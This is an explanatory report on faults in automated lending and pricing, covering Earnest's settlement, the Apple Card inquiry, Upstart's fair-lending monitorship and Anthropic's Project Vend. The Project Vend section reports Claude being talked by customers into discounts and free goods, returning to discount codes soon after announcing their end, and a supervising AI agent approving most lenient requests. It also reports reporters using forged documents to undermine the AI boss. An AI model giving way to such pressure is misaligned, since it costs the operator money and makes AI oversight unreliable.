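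Earnest's policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. The office alleges that, in practice, individual underwriters could change both the decision and the interest rate until 2018. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but did not explain how to balance them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm might get a better rate than her score justified. Staff had no set way to record exceptions, so Earnest could not have calculated a reliable override rate or checked whether the overrides were sound.

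The attorney general also alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans partly to copy underwriters' earlier refinancing decisions, which she considers arbitrary. The metals retailer's pricing models similarly copied salespeople's habits, but the retailer tested them in an experiment. Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact, so an underwriter's bias could have survived in the model even after the company stopped underwriters from overriding it.

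Until September 2017, the refinancing model used the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. A nurse who attended a college with a 12% default rate would get a lower score than a nurse with the same income and debts whose college had a 3% rate. The attorney general alleges that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

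Another Earnest rule, in use until June 2023, automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. The rule applied before applicants had submitted a full application, so underwriters had no chance to assess whether they could repay.

Earnest's adverse action notices could also give the wrong reason for a refusal. Employees picked reasons from a drop-down menu that did not include all the educational factors in the models. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a program to generate the reasons, but when it failed, an employee had to work out the reason without being able to see how the model had produced its decision. An applicant whose college had lowered her score might therefore have received a letter about something else and disputed the wrong thing.

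The settlement bars Earnest from using the cohort default rate or a college's rank in its models, and from automatically refusing applicants without a green card. The company must test its models and automatic refusal rules for unfair outcomes every year. It must keep records of underwriters' decisions for at least four years and make sure their overrides comply with discrimination law. An internal team must oversee the models and respond to employees who report possible bias.

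The settlement bans some inputs and requires tests of outcomes, the approach that Gillis prefers. Earnest must report to the attorney general for several years, but the settlement doesn't set targets for the company's approval rates or the accuracy of the company's notices.

### The couple with two Apple Cards

Public suspicion of Apple Card began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that he had received a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He complained that customer service staff blamed the algorithm and could not explain the difference. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap in his own household. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, set the limits.

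The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its report in March 2021. It analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact. Women and men with similar credit records had similar results. In the individual cases the department reviewed, the bank could cite lawful reasons, such as credit scores, debts and missed payments.

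A lender normally assesses each applicant's own credit record, although many couples had assumed that people who share their finances should get the same credit limit. If a wife has mostly used a card on her husband's account, her own record may be much thinner than his, even if they pay every bill together.

The department did criticize customer service and transparency. Goldman Sachs had reasons for its decisions, but applicants struggled to learn them, and some concluded that the software was sexist. After the complaints, the bank offered to reconsider credit limits if customers provided more information. Apple later allowed couples to share an account and build credit together.

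The inquiry cleared the card's lending decisions, though applicants in 2019 had struggled to get an explanation from the staff they reached. But in October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau penalised Apple and Goldman Sachs for mishandling customers' disputes about card transactions. Apple had failed to pass tens of thousands of these disputes on to the bank, so the people who were supposed to review them never saw them.

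### Upstart and the slightly less accurate model

Officials in New York compared men and women with similar credit records. This comparison can show whether a lender treats similar applicants alike, but not whether the lender could use another assessment method that refuses fewer members of one group. A dispute over Upstart, a US lending platform, was about the second question.

Upstart's software used information about applicants' education to predict whether they would repay. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, claimed that this raised costs for people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the analysis. In December 2020 it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model and publish reports.

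The monitor's tests found no evidence that any single input was a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age, but they could not rule out that several inputs together were. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) noted that the early tests had found no significant differences in price.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) treats an approval ratio below 0.90 as low enough to investigate, a stricter threshold than the common 0.80. Among the groups the monitor tested, only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90.

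The low ratio led the monitor to look for another model that would still meet Upstart's business needs while approving Black applicants at a rate closer to that of white applicants, though a low ratio doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. The monitor found one that would probably have qualified. But Upstart updated its software before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended a method for future models instead of that replacement.

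The disagreement was about how much accuracy Upstart should have to give up. Suppose its current model has an accuracy score of 80. Because any test covers only some applicants and future borrowers may behave differently, the model's true performance could be anywhere from 79 to 81. An alternative that refuses fewer Black applicants scores 79.6. Under Relman Colfax's method, the alternative is accurate enough because its score falls within that range.

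Upstart instead measured the difference between the two models directly. An unusually unpredictable group of borrowers would lower both scores, so the gap of 0.4 may be known more precisely than either score. If the plausible range for the gap is 0.2 to 0.6, the alternative model is almost certainly less accurate, and Upstart would reject it.

Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether one model predicts worse than the other. But, as the monitor points out, a real difference may still be too small to matter. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) warns that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model. The current model has usually been built to be as accurate as possible, so almost any alternative will be slightly less accurate.

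The monitor's range also has a weakness, because it measures uncertainty rather than financial cost. A score just inside the range might still cost investors a lot of money if they finance billions of dollars of loans. Upstart argued that its funding depends on very accurate predictions. The monitor's estimates of the financial effects were mixed. The alternative predicted defaults almost as well as the current model, but Upstart also has to predict early repayment. Lower returns for its lenders and investors could eventually hurt the company.

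A lender's own practices may offer a fairer test of how much performance loss is acceptable. Relman Colfax gives the example of a lender that keeps using a model until its performance has dropped by more than 5%. That lender would find it hard to argue that a 1% drop is unacceptable if accepting it would reduce racial disparities.

No court settled the question, and the monitor accepts that a court might side with Upstart. The proposal to remove the disparate impact test from Regulation B could also make the issue less pressing for lenders.

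Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every model update and looks for alternatives whenever the approval ratio falls below 0.90. It uses a newer search technique only when the ratio is below 0.80, because of the cost. The monitor did not check how well this technique works.

Before the monitoring began, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. For example, if graduates of these colleges earn $50,000 on average and graduates of one of them earn $55,000, Upstart treats that college as 10% above average, even if the average elsewhere is $60,000.

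National Mortgage News reported that when the approval gap became public, Upstart called it an industry-wide problem that reflected decades of racial inequality, including in credit scores. Relman Colfax partly agrees, noting that it often finds such gaps in other lenders' models. The joint announcement in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) confirms that the two sides never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up.

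### Claude as a shopkeeper

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, ran a much smaller test of automated pricing in its San Francisco office. In Project Vend, Claude managed a small shop there for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. Staff at Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, restocked the shop.

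Claude's instructions were to make a profit and avoid running out of money. It had no minimum margin and could offer discounts without approval. Anthropic employees soon talked it into giving them discount codes, and some got products for free. One pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were employees. Claude agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

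Claude also missed chances to make money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. The largest loss came from metal cubes, which had become an office joke. Claude bought many of them and sold them below cost. Over the month, the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

A price floor built into the checkout would have prevented some of these losses by blocking the sale of cubes below cost, whatever customers argued on Slack. But it would not have made Claude accept the $100 offer, and it would need an exception for food about to expire.

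In December 2025 Anthropic described a second phase with newer versions of Claude and shops in other cities. Claude could now see what each item had cost, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Money-losing weeks became rare. Anthropic considered the required procedures especially useful, but it had changed the models, tools and instructions together, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much each contributed.

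Anthropic also added a second AI agent to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items fell by half. But the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic would have thought the supervision was a great success if it had looked only at discounts, but much of the generosity had shifted to refunds and store credits. Both agents used the same kind of model, which may be why the supervisor had some of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

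A trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom ended worse. Reporters persuaded the shopkeeper to give away nearly everything, including a games console, and used forged company documents to undermine its AI boss. The shop lost more than $1,000. The reporters were trying to break the system, as were some of Anthropic's employees, and several newer versions of Claude have come out since, so neither trial provides a good estimate of what an AI shopkeeper would lose today with ordinary customers. But both show that customers can talk an AI shopkeeper into a discount, a risk that conventional pricing software such as Zalando's optimiser doesn't have.

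### Who noticed, and what they could see

| Case | Who drew attention to the problem | What investigators could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Instacart | Consumer groups and volunteers | Prices on shoppers' screens |
| RealPage | Journalists | Internal documents and data, once the government investigated |
| Earnest | A state attorney general | Policies, internal chats and model inputs |
| Apple Card | A customer | The bank's records and applicant data |
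| Upstart | An advocacy group | Models and data that the company agreed to share |
| Project Vend | The company itself | The shop's accounts and conversations |

Customers are good at noticing that something looks wrong, but they can't easily find the cause. Hansson knew what credit limit his wife had received, but he would have needed the bank's data to find out whether other women with similar credit records were treated the same way.

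A company's wrong explanations can also hide a problem from the people affected. An Earnest applicant could not have complained about the cohort default rate if her refusal letter gave another reason. The attorney general found the mismatch by comparing the letters with the company's records. The power to examine such records helps regulators find hidden faults, but they have to decide which firm to investigate first.

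These six cases can't show how common such faults are, or which kind of investigator finds the most. The consumer groups chose Instacart because it was large, and regulators often keep an inquiry private when they find nothing wrong. The Apple Card report was an exception, and the department might not have published it if the complaint had been less famous. A lender with few customers could have the same faults as Earnest for years without a journalist or prosecutor noticing.

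Companies can find many of these problems before outsiders do. Earnest had the applications, the models' scores and the letters it sent, so it could have compared a sample of refusals with the reasons given in those letters. Anthropic learned about its AI shopkeeper's discounts from records that any online shop keeps.
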